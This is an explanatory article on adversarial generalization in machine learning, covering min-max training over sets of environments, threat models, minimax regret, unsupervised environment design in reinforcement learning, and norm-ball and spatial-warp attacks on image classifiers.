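# Adversarial generalization: training a model for the worst environment in a chosen set

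## The problem: an unknown deployment environment and a worst-case answer

Adversarial generalization is a way of training a machine-learning model when nobody knows in advance what conditions it will face. The trainer chooses a set of situations the model might meet, imagines an opponent who picks the worst of them, and trains the model to do as well as it can there. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues define the term this way in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). The idea goes back to the statistics of the 1930s.

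### Environments, risk and ordinary training

An environment is a probability distribution over inputs and correct answers. For a model that reads X-rays, one hospital's scanner and patients make up one environment, and the hospital across town is another. Environments can also differ because the data come from different subpopulations, experimental conditions or periods of time, as Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) note in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake, and a model's risk in an environment is its expected loss there:

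$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $P_e$ is the distribution that defines environment $e$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer, the risk is the error rate.

Nobody can compute a risk exactly, because only examples from $P_e$ are available. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average loss on the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain that this works only if the training data, the test data and the data in actual use all come from the same distribution. Under that condition, and given enough examples, ERM finds a model whose risk is close to the lowest that any model of its class could reach. This guarantee covers only the average loss. A model can be badly wrong on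 inputs that are rare in the training distribution and still have excellent test accuracy, because rare inputs barely affect the average.

Distribution shift occurs when the environment after training differs from the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts loungewear sales from the date. Its forecasts might have held up well before the Covid pandemic, but sales jumped when the lockdowns came. The inputs were still ordinary dates, but the right answer for them had changed, which is called concept shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answers stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes an image classifier that had learned to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them and failed on cows at the beach.

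The usual remedy is to collect new data and retrain the model. This costs money every time, and it happens after the model has been wrong for a while.

### Guessing, or preparing for the worst

Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish two ways a trainer can prepare for an unknown environment. One is to make an educated guess about how the new environment will differ and train for that difference. For example, a trainer who suspects that a classifier relies on the background can train it to ignore the background. This approach is practical and often takes few resources, and a good guess may be enough. But it offers no guarantee, and the trainer may not find out that the guess was wrong until the model is in use.

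The other response is to fix a set of possible environments and train the model to perform as well as possible in the worst of them. The model will then perform at least that well in every other environment in the set. This guarantee doesn't extend to environments outside the set, and the result can be unrealistically pessimistic for those inside it. According to the textbook, the choice between the two responses depends on the application, which seems right.

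Its running example shows the limits of guessing what a model will face in deployment. A system has learned to recognise the people in an office. A trainer could reasonably anticipate that one of them may turn up in a party costume or a colleague's jacket. But one of them may also wear a mask of somebody else's face to get past the system. Training on last year's masks is then of limited use, because the person can pick a different mask.

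When no one is trying to fool the model, the choice of training objective depends on what the known environments represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends a worst-case objective when the environments are subpopulations whose proportions may change in deployment. If the environments instead result from interventions that altered incidental correlations but left a causal rule intact, the book favours searching for that rule, though this too relies on an educated guess about what will not change.

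### The objective and its three ingredients

Preparing for the worst has a compact mathematical form:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\;R_e(f)$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models the trainer can choose from, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments that might occur. The inner problem is to find the environment where a given model's risk is highest, and the outer problem is to choose the model that makes this highest risk as low as possible. ERM on the same environments would replace the maximum with an average weighted by each environment's share of the training data.

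Mucsányi and colleagues call the opponent who solves the inner problem the devil. The more common term is attacker, even when the opponent doesn't represent a real person. To specify an attacker, the trainer has to make three choices.

- **The adversarial goal** is the quantity the attacker tries to make large, and it decides which environment counts as worst. In the formula it is the risk. It could also be the regret, meaning the model's loss minus the loss of the best model available for that environment, and then a different environment might come out worst.
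- **The strategy space** is the set $\mathcal{E}$ from which the attacker may choose. It can hold a handful of hospitals, or every picture that differs from a given picture by a small amount in each pixel.
- **The attacker's knowledge** is what the attacker knows about the model when choosing. It may extend to every weight (a white-box attack) or only to the answers the model returns (a black-box attack).

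The order of the two operations in the formula determines what the attacker knows. The maximum comes after the trainer has fixed $f$, so the attacker chooses with full knowledge of the finished model. An attacker who knows less can do at most this much damage, and will usually do less.

An attacker trying to evade malware detection software wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, and has no interest in getting a harmless program flagged. The strategy space consists of all modifications that leave the program's malicious function working, including large ones such as inserting long stretches of code that never run. The attacker may own a copy of the detector, or may only be able to submit files and read the verdicts.

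A claim that such a detector is "robust" can't be checked unless it names these three things. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. A claim of robustness tends to be either impossible to refute or trivially false without a threat model, which is security researchers' term for assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

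If the strategy space isn't stated, a critic can claim to have broken an image classifier by flipping bits in its weights, or by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The defender can reply that such attacks were never meant to count, and can say the same about every later attack. If the attacker's goal isn't stated, two people can watch an attacker make the malware detector flag harmless programs and disagree about whether the detector failed. If the attacker's knowledge isn't stated, a detector that withstood someone unaware of its defences can be mistaken for one that would withstand someone who had studied them. Carlini and colleagues regard a test against an unaware attacker as a bare minimum that in no way suggests the defence will survive later attacks.

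To refute a robustness claim, a critic must also keep to the stated threat model. Suppose a defender claims robustness to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5. An attack that uses a larger change may show that the defence has little practical value, which is worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim.

### Two models in three environments

The model with the lowest average error can differ from the model with the lowest worst-case error, as this invented example shows. In it, 90% of the training data come from environment E1, 9% from E2 and 1% from E3. The entries are error rates.

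| | E1 | E2 | E3 | Average with weights 90/9/1 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 4% | 40% | 2.56% | 40% |
| Model B | 8% | 9% | 12% | 8.13% | 12% |

ERM selects A because B makes more than three times as many mistakes on the training mix. A's 40% error rate in E3 adds only 0.4 percentage points to its average, because E3 supplies one example in a hundred. The min-max objective selects B.

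Deployment need not be E1, E2 or E3 in pure form. It may be a mixture, in which each example comes from E1 with probability $q_1$, from E2 with probability $q_2$ and from E3 with probability $q_3$. These weights are never negative and add up to 1. An expected loss over a mixture is the weighted sum of the expected losses over its parts, so B's error rate in the mixture, in per cent, is

$$8q_1 + 9q_2 + 12q_3 \;\le\; 12\,(q_1+q_2+q_3) \;=\; 12.$$

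The bound holds whatever the weights are, and the trainer never has to estimate them. Equality occurs when all the weight falls on E3. Freni and colleagues state the general theorem: for any model, the highest risk over all mixtures of the training environments equals the highest risk over the training environments themselves. Checking three environments therefore settles infinitely many. (The 12% has to be B's true error rate; a finite test sample gives only an estimate of it.)

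Model A makes fewer mistakes than B until E3's share of the data reaches a threshold between 15% and 18%, depending on how the rest is split between E1 and E2. A trainer who is certain that E3 will stay at 1% gives up 5.57 percentage points of accuracy by choosing B. A trainer who thinks E3 might grow to a third of the data should choose B.

Now suppose the model meets a fourth environment, E4, that is not a mixture of the other three for any weights $q_1$, $q_2$, $q_3$. The inequality does not apply, and B's error rate there could be anything from 0 to 100%. *Risk Extrapolation* gives an example using coloured handwritten digits. In the training environments, a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does, but in the test environment the link between colour and label is reversed. A model that relies on colour can do acceptably in the worst training environment, and in every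 mixture of the training environments, yet do badly in the test environment. In that experiment, the model with the lowest worst-case risk over the two training environments was not the best choice, because doing well on the reversed colours required accepting a higher risk in training.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes robustness as a goal from robust optimisation as a method. The method interpolates between the environments in the training set, and robustness during training does not guarantee robustness afterwards. Robustness in deployment therefore depends heavily on how the trainer chooses the set.

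### From Wald's rule to threat models

The statistician Abraham Wald defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper, according to the University of St Andrews' biography *Abraham Wald*. Wald's rule chooses the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. It has the form of a game in which the decision-maker moves first and an opponent representing nature replies, knowing that move. If the decisions are models and nature's replies are environments, this is the min-max objective. Scholars have disagreed about how much John von Neumann's 1928 paper influenced this work, according to a second biographical page at the University of St Andrews.

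Engineers and operations researchers adopted the worst-case view for problems with uncertain quantities, and by the 1970s robust optimisation was a separate discipline. A designer who does not know the exact strength of a material specifies a set of possible strengths and looks for a design that meets its constraints even at the worst one. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) treats a probability distribution as the unknown and minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions. This set is the strategy space, which the DRO literature calls the ambiguity set or uncertainty set.

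The opponent in these traditions was hypothetical, but computer security researchers faced real attackers. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first work on adversarial machine learning to 2004. Dalvi and colleagues showed that year, as Lowd and Meek did soon afterwards, that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues sorted the possible attacks on learning systems into categories, and later researchers extended that scheme to describe an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and Roli use this description to state the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker searches the permitted manipulations for the one that best serves the goal, given what the attacker knows. All this was in place before 2014, when researchers found that image-recognition networks were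 vulnerable to changes too small for people to see. Many papers wrongly date the field from that year.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, along with the type of AI system and the stage at which the attack occurs. Capability corresponds roughly to the strategy space, but the security term is broader because it also covers poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. In adversarial generalization, the attacker acts only once there is a model to attack.

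Carlini and colleagues give a reason to test a system against an attacker, as security researchers do, even where nobody has a motive to attack it. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random trials. A test of a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system almost always looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it. If a strong attacker finds nothing, that is better evidence of safety than a million random trials without a failure.

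### A second meaning of the term

Learning theorists use nearly the same words for something else. In their usage, adversarially robust generalization concerns the difference between a model's loss under attack on its training examples and its loss under attack on new examples from the same distribution. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, study this gap for an attacker who may change each number in an input by at most $\epsilon$:

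$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x_i'),y_i)$$

The first term is the expected loss under attack over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the second is the average of that loss over the $n$ training examples. The attacker has the same goal, strategy space and knowledge in both terms, which differ only in the examples they cover.

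The gap can be very large. Yin and colleagues cite a network trained adversarially, meaning on inputs altered to raise its loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it classified about 96% of the training pictures correctly under attack but only 47% of the test pictures. The attacker stayed within the strategy space, and the pictures came from the expected distribution. Model B in the table could have the opposite problem. With plenty of data, its error rates in E1, E2 and E3 might be accurate to a fraction of a point, yet it could still fail badly in E4.

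More training can make the gap worse. In experiments on the same photographs, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that accuracy under attack on test pictures peaks and then declines, while the error on the training pictures keeps falling. The effect is stronger when the attacker may make larger changes. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) find a matching pattern in theory in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*. For convex losses, and for training spread over a network of cooperating machines, their bound on the gap grows with both the size of the permitted change and the number of training steps. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists the problem, which it calls "robust generalization", as a persistent challenge.

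## Choosing the adversarial goal: what counts as the worst environment

Two trainers who use the same strategy space can get different models if they give the attacker different goals. The table lists four common goals. In it, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Goal | What the attacker maximises | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | $R_e(f)$, over environments $e$ | A mistake costs the same wherever it happens, and no environment is hopeless |
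| Highest regret | $R_e(f)-\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R_e(g)$, over environments $e$ | Some environments are much noisier or harder than others |
| Any error (untargeted) | $\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y]$, over permitted versions $x'$ of an input with right answer $y$ | The opponent gains from every mistake, or nobody knows what the opponent wants |
| One particular error (targeted) | $\mathbf{1}[f(x')=t]$, over the same versions $x'$ | The opponent gains only if the model answers $t$ |

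Worst-group loss and conditional value at risk, which is the average loss on the worst-hit share of cases, are special cases of highest loss.

### Highest loss or highest regret

An invented example has two environments. In the noisy one, even the best model gets 30% of cases wrong, and in the clean one, the best model gets 5% wrong.

| | Error, noisy | Error, clean | Highest error | Highest regret |
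|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 20% | 30% | 15 points |
| Model Y | 33% | 6% | 33% | 3 points |

A trainer who minimises the highest error chooses X. In the clean environment, X makes four times as many mistakes as it needs to, but this doesn't affect the choice because the clean environment never has the highest error. A trainer who minimises the highest regret chooses Y. Y also makes fewer mistakes overall than X unless more than 82% of cases come from the noisy environment. X is still the better choice if the error rate has a hard limit, for instance if the system becomes useless once 31% of its answers are wrong.

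The guarantee for mixtures carries over to regret. No single model can do better on a mixture than a team of specialists, one for each environment, so for mixture weights $q_e$

$$R_q(f)-\min_{g}R_q(g)\;\le\;\sum_e q_e\Big(R_e(f)-\min_{g}R_e(g)\Big)\;\le\;\max_e\Big(R_e(f)-\min_{g}R_e(g)\Big).$$

However the two environments are mixed, Y's error rate is therefore within 3 points of the best available.

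Unequal noise can do more damage than the example suggests. Freni and colleagues prove that minimising the highest squared error can amount to learning only the noisiest training environment. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) reports a similar effect in data compression, where a model describes data from several domains with a few numbers and then reconstructs them. When the training data from some domains contained more noise than others, minimising the highest regret gave roughly the same solution as training without the extra noise. Minimising the highest reconstruction error gave a worse solution, even though the test measured the highest reconstruction error on data without the extra noise. So regret can be the better training goal even for someone who cares only about loss.

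### What minimax regret optimisation proves

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 because Wald's rule seemed too conservative. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) applied it to machine learning. In the paper's setup, the trainer has $n$ examples from one distribution and a finite list of ways to reweight them, each representing a possible test distribution.

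They first show that the two goals can disagree, using a problem small enough to check by hand. The task is to guess a number, and the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the number. The number is always 0.1 in one environment, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. The trainer may guess 0.3 or 0.6.

| Guess | Loss, constant number | Loss, coin toss | Highest loss | Highest regret |
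|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the highest loss selects 0.6, which is far from 0.1, to save 0.03 on a coin toss that nobody can predict.

Their main theorem covers losses between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than $B$. If $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest worst-case regret on the training examples, then with high probability

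$$\max_{P}\,\mathrm{Regret}_P(\hat f)\;\le\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\max_{P}\,\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

leaving out factors for the complexity of the model class and the length of the list. The first term on the right is the lowest worst-case regret that any model in the class could achieve. If no single model comes close to the specialists everywhere, this term is large and more data won't reduce it. If one model is nearly as good as every specialist, the loss is squared error and the class contains all averages of its members, the remaining error shrinks like $B/n$. Training for the highest loss doesn't share this advantage. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case under the same assumptions where its excess worst-case loss shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

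The trainer finds the model through a repeated game. First, the trainer fits the best model for each reweighted distribution in the list, as a baseline for regret. In each round, the trainer fits a model to a weighted mix of these distributions, then raises the weight of those where that model's regret was high. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of the number of examples, and the computation per round grows with the length of the list, so the method suits lists of modest size.

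Regret has its own way of going wrong, which Agarwal and Zhang illustrate with three models whose losses look like this:

| | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects Model 2, which is better than Model 3 by 0.01 in the first environment but worse by 0.5 in the second. Minimising the highest loss selects Model 3, which is arguably the right choice. Minimax regret prefers Model 2 because it measures regret in the first environment against Model 1's perfect score, which neither of the other models comes close to. Overfitting can produce a model like Model 1. A high regret in an environment with few examples is therefore suspect, since a flexible model may have fitted those few perfectly.

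*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) raises two further objections from optimisation. The first is that a minimax-regret decision can give less protection in the worst case than trusting the prediction, because it trades safety for gains in the most favourable cases. The second is that regret is intractable to compute outside a few toy problems, even when the original problem is a simple linear programme. Their alternative compares a decision's worst-case loss with the lowest worst-case loss that any decision could guarantee, and controls this gap for every size of the strategy space at once. In their experiments it gave a better trade-off between average and worst-case performance. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes the same trade-off for automatic controllers, where minimising regret gives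 more balanced performance across the strategy space but possibly a higher worst-case loss.

### Environments that nobody can solve

The difference between loss and regret is clearest in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Its strategy for choosing actions is called a policy, and the total reward it collects is its return. For example, the environment might be a maze in which the attacker places the walls. If the attacker's goal is a low return, it can wall off the exit. Every policy then fails equally, so the agent learns nothing.

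Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this with a method called PAIRED. It trains three networks together: the protagonist, which is the agent meant for deployment; the antagonist, which learns the same task; and the attacker, which designs the environments. In each round the attacker lays out a maze $\theta$ and both agents attempt it several times. The estimate of regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

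$$\mathrm{Regret}(\theta)\;\approx\;\max_{\tau^A}U_\theta(\tau^A)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U_\theta(\tau^P)\big]$$

Here $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are attempts by the antagonist and the protagonist, and $U_\theta$ is the return. The attacker and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it. The attacker scores zero on an unsolvable maze, because both agents fail. If the agents' reward includes a bonus for speed, the attacker scores highest with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

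Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the attacker and the antagonist jointly play their best reply, the protagonist's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. They acknowledge that training may never reach an equilibrium. They also prove that when returns for success and failure fall into clearly separate ranges, and some policy succeeds in every solvable environment, minimising worst-case regret produces such a policy. Minimising the highest loss may not produce one, because if even one maze is unsolvable, every policy fails in its worst case.

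The agents were tested on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED agents solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of attempts and the one named Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimising attacker solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. In another experiment, the attacker applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the attacker reached full strength after 300 rounds, the return-minimising version drove the robot's return to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED version kept the task solvable.

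An attacker that maximizes regret also tends to avoid environments that are possible but very hard, since there may be little room for improvement there. A trainer who needs the best performance in the hardest realistic conditions may not want that. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, keep the goal of a low return but exclude infeasible environments. The trainer sets a threshold $\lambda$, and an environment is feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least $\lambda$ in it. The attacker receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible one. The method checks feasibility by training a separate policy on each environment the attacker proposes.

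Their simplest test is a small platform surrounded by lava, with a hidden goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step until it finds the goal, up to 20 steps, and 15 points for stepping into the lava. The attacker may put the goal in the lava, which makes the task infeasible at $\lambda=-10$. Against an ordinary return-minimising attacker, the agent learned to jump into the lava immediately, because a long search loses more points. Training on random goals had the same result, since most random positions were in the lava. A regret-maximising attacker mostly chose goals on the platform, but not in the mix that best prepares an agent for the hardest of them. The feasibility method achieved the best worst-case return on feasible goals.

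In tests on three simulated robots, with three thresholds each, the feasibility method again did well at every threshold, while regret was adequate only at some. These comparisons measured worst-case return within the feasible set, which is what the feasibility method optimises. They are evidence that the method reaches its goal, but they don't show whether a trainer should prefer that goal to regret. Setting the threshold too high excludes difficult conditions that will really occur, and setting it too low readmits hopeless ones. Lanier and colleagues also had the attacker draw candidate environments at random instead of training it to find hard ones, and random drawing may not work when an environment has many adjustable features.

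### Estimating regret without the best policy

Computing exact regret requires the best possible policy for every environment, which nobody has in complex settings. PAIRED uses its antagonist as a stand-in for that policy. If the antagonist fails in a solvable maze, the measured regret is about zero, so the attacker gets almost no reward for choosing that maze. Other methods estimate regret from the agent's own past returns or prediction errors. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting what the environment will do next, and proves a tighter bound on the approximation error.

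*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual approximations of regret tracked the agent's success rate and did not correlate with regret, so agents spent much of their training on environments they had already mastered. The paper instead trains agents on environments they solve some of the time. It scores each environment by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score is highest when $p$ is one half and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score. The score is easy to estimate, but using it gives up the worst-case guarantee, because a solvable environment where the agent always fails also scores zero.

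Training can stall even when regret is computed exactly. If the agent can't see a feature of a maze that it needs to know to act well there, some regret in that maze is unavoidable. Once that is the highest regret left, the attacker keeps choosing that maze, although the agent has nothing more to learn from it. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, observed this stagnation and proposed an algorithm that keeps improving the policy in other environments while holding the worst-case regret at its minimum.

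The clearest recent evidence about how much the estimate matters comes from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner gets an almost perfect average return but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. They prove that training to maximize average return permits this policy if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. They also prove that, if the agent can see the whole maze, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any distribution over the permitted mazes.

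In the experiments, training on randomly drawn mazes failed until about 10% of them had the cheese away from the corner, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. In a harder task with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than random sampling because it estimated the best possible return from the highest return seen so far, which was too low in the rare revealing mazes. When the researchers computed the best return exactly, the same method worked in every task, even with one revealing maze in 100,000. These results assume that the reward is also correct in the rare mazes, which a designer who never thought of them may not have ensured.

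Language models now design such environments for their own training. In SPADE, a system by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), one model writes a training environment as a computer program, adds a hint, and attempts the task with and without the hint. The difference in reward is the estimate of regret. An impossible task scores zero because the hint doesn't help, but so does a solvable task if the model can't write a useful hint for it. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 5.3 points higher than when trained on the best fixed set of environments. These average scores support using regret to choose useful training environments, but they don't test worst-case robustness.

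### Any error, or one particular error

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld argue in *Adversaries with Incentives* (2024) that real attackers prefer some wrong answers to others. The usual assumption, when the attacker changes single inputs, is that any wrong answer will do. But a seller on an online market wants a product to look more expensive, never cheaper, and someone tampering with road signs gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from swapping two signs with similar effects.

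They describe the opponent by a utility $u(y,y')$, which is 1 if the opponent gains when the model answers $y'$ to an input whose right answer is $y$, and 0 otherwise. The trainer chooses a set $U$ of plausible utilities and solves

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{u\in U}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,f(x+\delta_u))\big],\qquad \delta_u=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes to an input. If $U$ contains every possible utility, this is ordinary adversarial training, because the worst opponent is then the one who gains from every error. If $U$ contains only an opponent who gains from nothing, it is ordinary training without an attacker.

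The tests used the CIFAR-10 photographs, whose classes divide into animals and vehicles. Ordinary adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93.1% to 79.8%. The trained network's accuracy was 45.5% against an opponent who gained from any error, and averaged 69.9% against opponents who gained from only one wrong answer per class. Much of the protection was therefore against attacks that these last opponents would never make. Training against the opponent's actual targets raised accuracy by another 6 to 10 points on average, depending on the opponent's strength.

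A trainer will rarely know the exact targets, so Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried broad sets, such as all opponents who gain only when the network mistakes an animal for a vehicle or the reverse. An opponent who gains from all of these errors is at least as dangerous as any other in the set, so training against that one covers the whole set and takes no more compute than adversarial training. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent.

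| Training | Unaltered pictures | Opponent gains only from a change of category | Opponent gains from any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| With the smaller incentive set | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |

Training against the smaller set raises accuracy by 5.3 points on unaltered pictures and by 6.0 points against the expected opponent. If the trainer has misjudged the incentives and the opponent gains from any error, it lowers accuracy by 12.1 points. Assuming that opponents stay within a category, for example by turning a dog into a cat, helped much less. Accuracy against those opponents rose from 49.6% to 52.5%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell slightly. Attacks designed to cause any error tend to stay within a category anyway, so this assumption rules out few of the attacks that matter.

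A trainer can hedge by training mostly against the expected opponent and sometimes against others chosen at random. In the tests with a single useful wrong answer for each class, hedging reduced the damage from a wrong guess and kept some of the gain from a right one, even when it made up 80% of the training. But adversarial training protected against the worst unexpected opponent better than any amount of hedging did. A smaller incentive set is a reasonable choice when the opponent's motive follows from the situation, as it does for the seller, but it is risky when the motive is only a guess.

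### Goals that do not match the harm

An attacker's gain from an error can differ from the harm to the defender. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), the trainer fills in a table with how much each possible confusion between classes would harm the system's owner, then trains the model to resist the more harmful ones. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses a similar table but enters zero for errors that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause. A trainer needs to consider both gain and harm, because an error that harms nobody isn't worth defending against even if an attacker wants it, and harmful errors may still happen by accident.

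Many published attacks aim only to lower accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues call this a very poor goal for someone who attacks a model through a public interface, because accuracy falls only on inputs the attacker made, and only the attacker sees the wrong answers. To spoil other people's answers, the attacker would have to alter their inputs before they reach the model, and someone with that much access might as well change the answers directly.

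The objection doesn't apply when somebody acts on the model's answer. A criminal who disguises a malicious program also attacks only their own input, but the detector's mistake lets the program onto someone else's computer. Similarly, if someone disguises their face as a colleague's, a face recognition model's mistake can let them into the office. A user who coaxes dangerous instructions out of a chatbot wants harmful output, which accuracy doesn't measure.

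## Strategy spaces that change single inputs, and how to train against them

The simplest attacker to train against changes each input separately. For an input $x$ with right answer $y$, the strategy space is a set $S(x)$ of permitted versions of $x$, and the attacker picks the version that gives the model the highest loss. A rule for picking versions turns the original data distribution $P$ into a new environment. Since the choice for one input places no limit on the choice for the next, the worst environment is the one where every input takes its own worst form. The min-max objective then becomes

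$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The maximum now sits inside the average, so a trainer can solve the inner problem one example at a time. (One can also describe this attacker as moving probability mass over short distances, which leads to the Wasserstein sets of distributionally robust optimisation.)

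### Which changes to permit

Most research uses norm balls, which limit the size of the change $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the input:

$$S(x)=\{x+\delta:\ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\}.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the radius, and $p$ determines how to measure the size of the change $\delta$. Under the max-norm ($p=\infty$), no number in the input may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the Euclidean norm ($p=2$), the limit applies to the length of $\delta$ as a vector, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Setting $p=1$ limits the sum of the absolute changes, and $p=0$ limits how many numbers may change, however large each change is. Each CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual max-norm radius for these photographs is 8/255, so each value may change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to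 255.

Each norm covers different attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model can withstand small changes spread across the whole input and still be much weaker against large changes in a few places. They also found that changing the radius from the value used by RobustBench, the standard leaderboard of robust image classifiers, moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the Euclidean ranking. They therefore recommend reporting accuracy across the whole range of radii.

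Norm balls are easy to compute with, but they match human perception poorly. If a 32-by-32 picture with a black left half and a white right half were shifted sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone would notice. But the shift switches one column of 32 pixels between black and white in all three color channels. The max-norm distance between the two pictures is then 1, about 32 times the usual radius, and the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{96}\approx 9.8$, against a usual radius of 0.5. As Mucsányi and colleagues explain, a model could therefore resist every change in a small norm ball and still fail on a one-pixel shift.

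The ball can also include visible changes, such as faint noise on a clean, uniform surface. Some permitted changes alter the right answer. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best model. From this small test they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their original labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at a max-norm radius of 0.7, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The test attack must have been too weak, because an attacker can turn every picture the same grey at a radius of 0.5.

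Small spatial warps cover the shifts that norm balls leave out. The attacker gives every pixel a displacement vector $v=(v_1,v_2)$, and the radius limits the total variation of these vectors, which measures how much neighbouring pixels move differently:

$$\|v\|_{\mathrm{TV}}=\int \|\nabla v_1\|_2+\|\nabla v_2\|_2\;dx\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

If all pixels move together, the total variation of their displacements is zero, so this measure doesn't limit how far the whole picture can shift. It also sometimes differs from human judgement. If a small ball jumps across an otherwise still picture, the total variation is low, but people see the difference at once. To draw the warped picture, the attacker finds the point in the original where each new pixel gets its colour and interpolates between the nearest pixels. Moving the original pixels to their new positions instead would leave holes.

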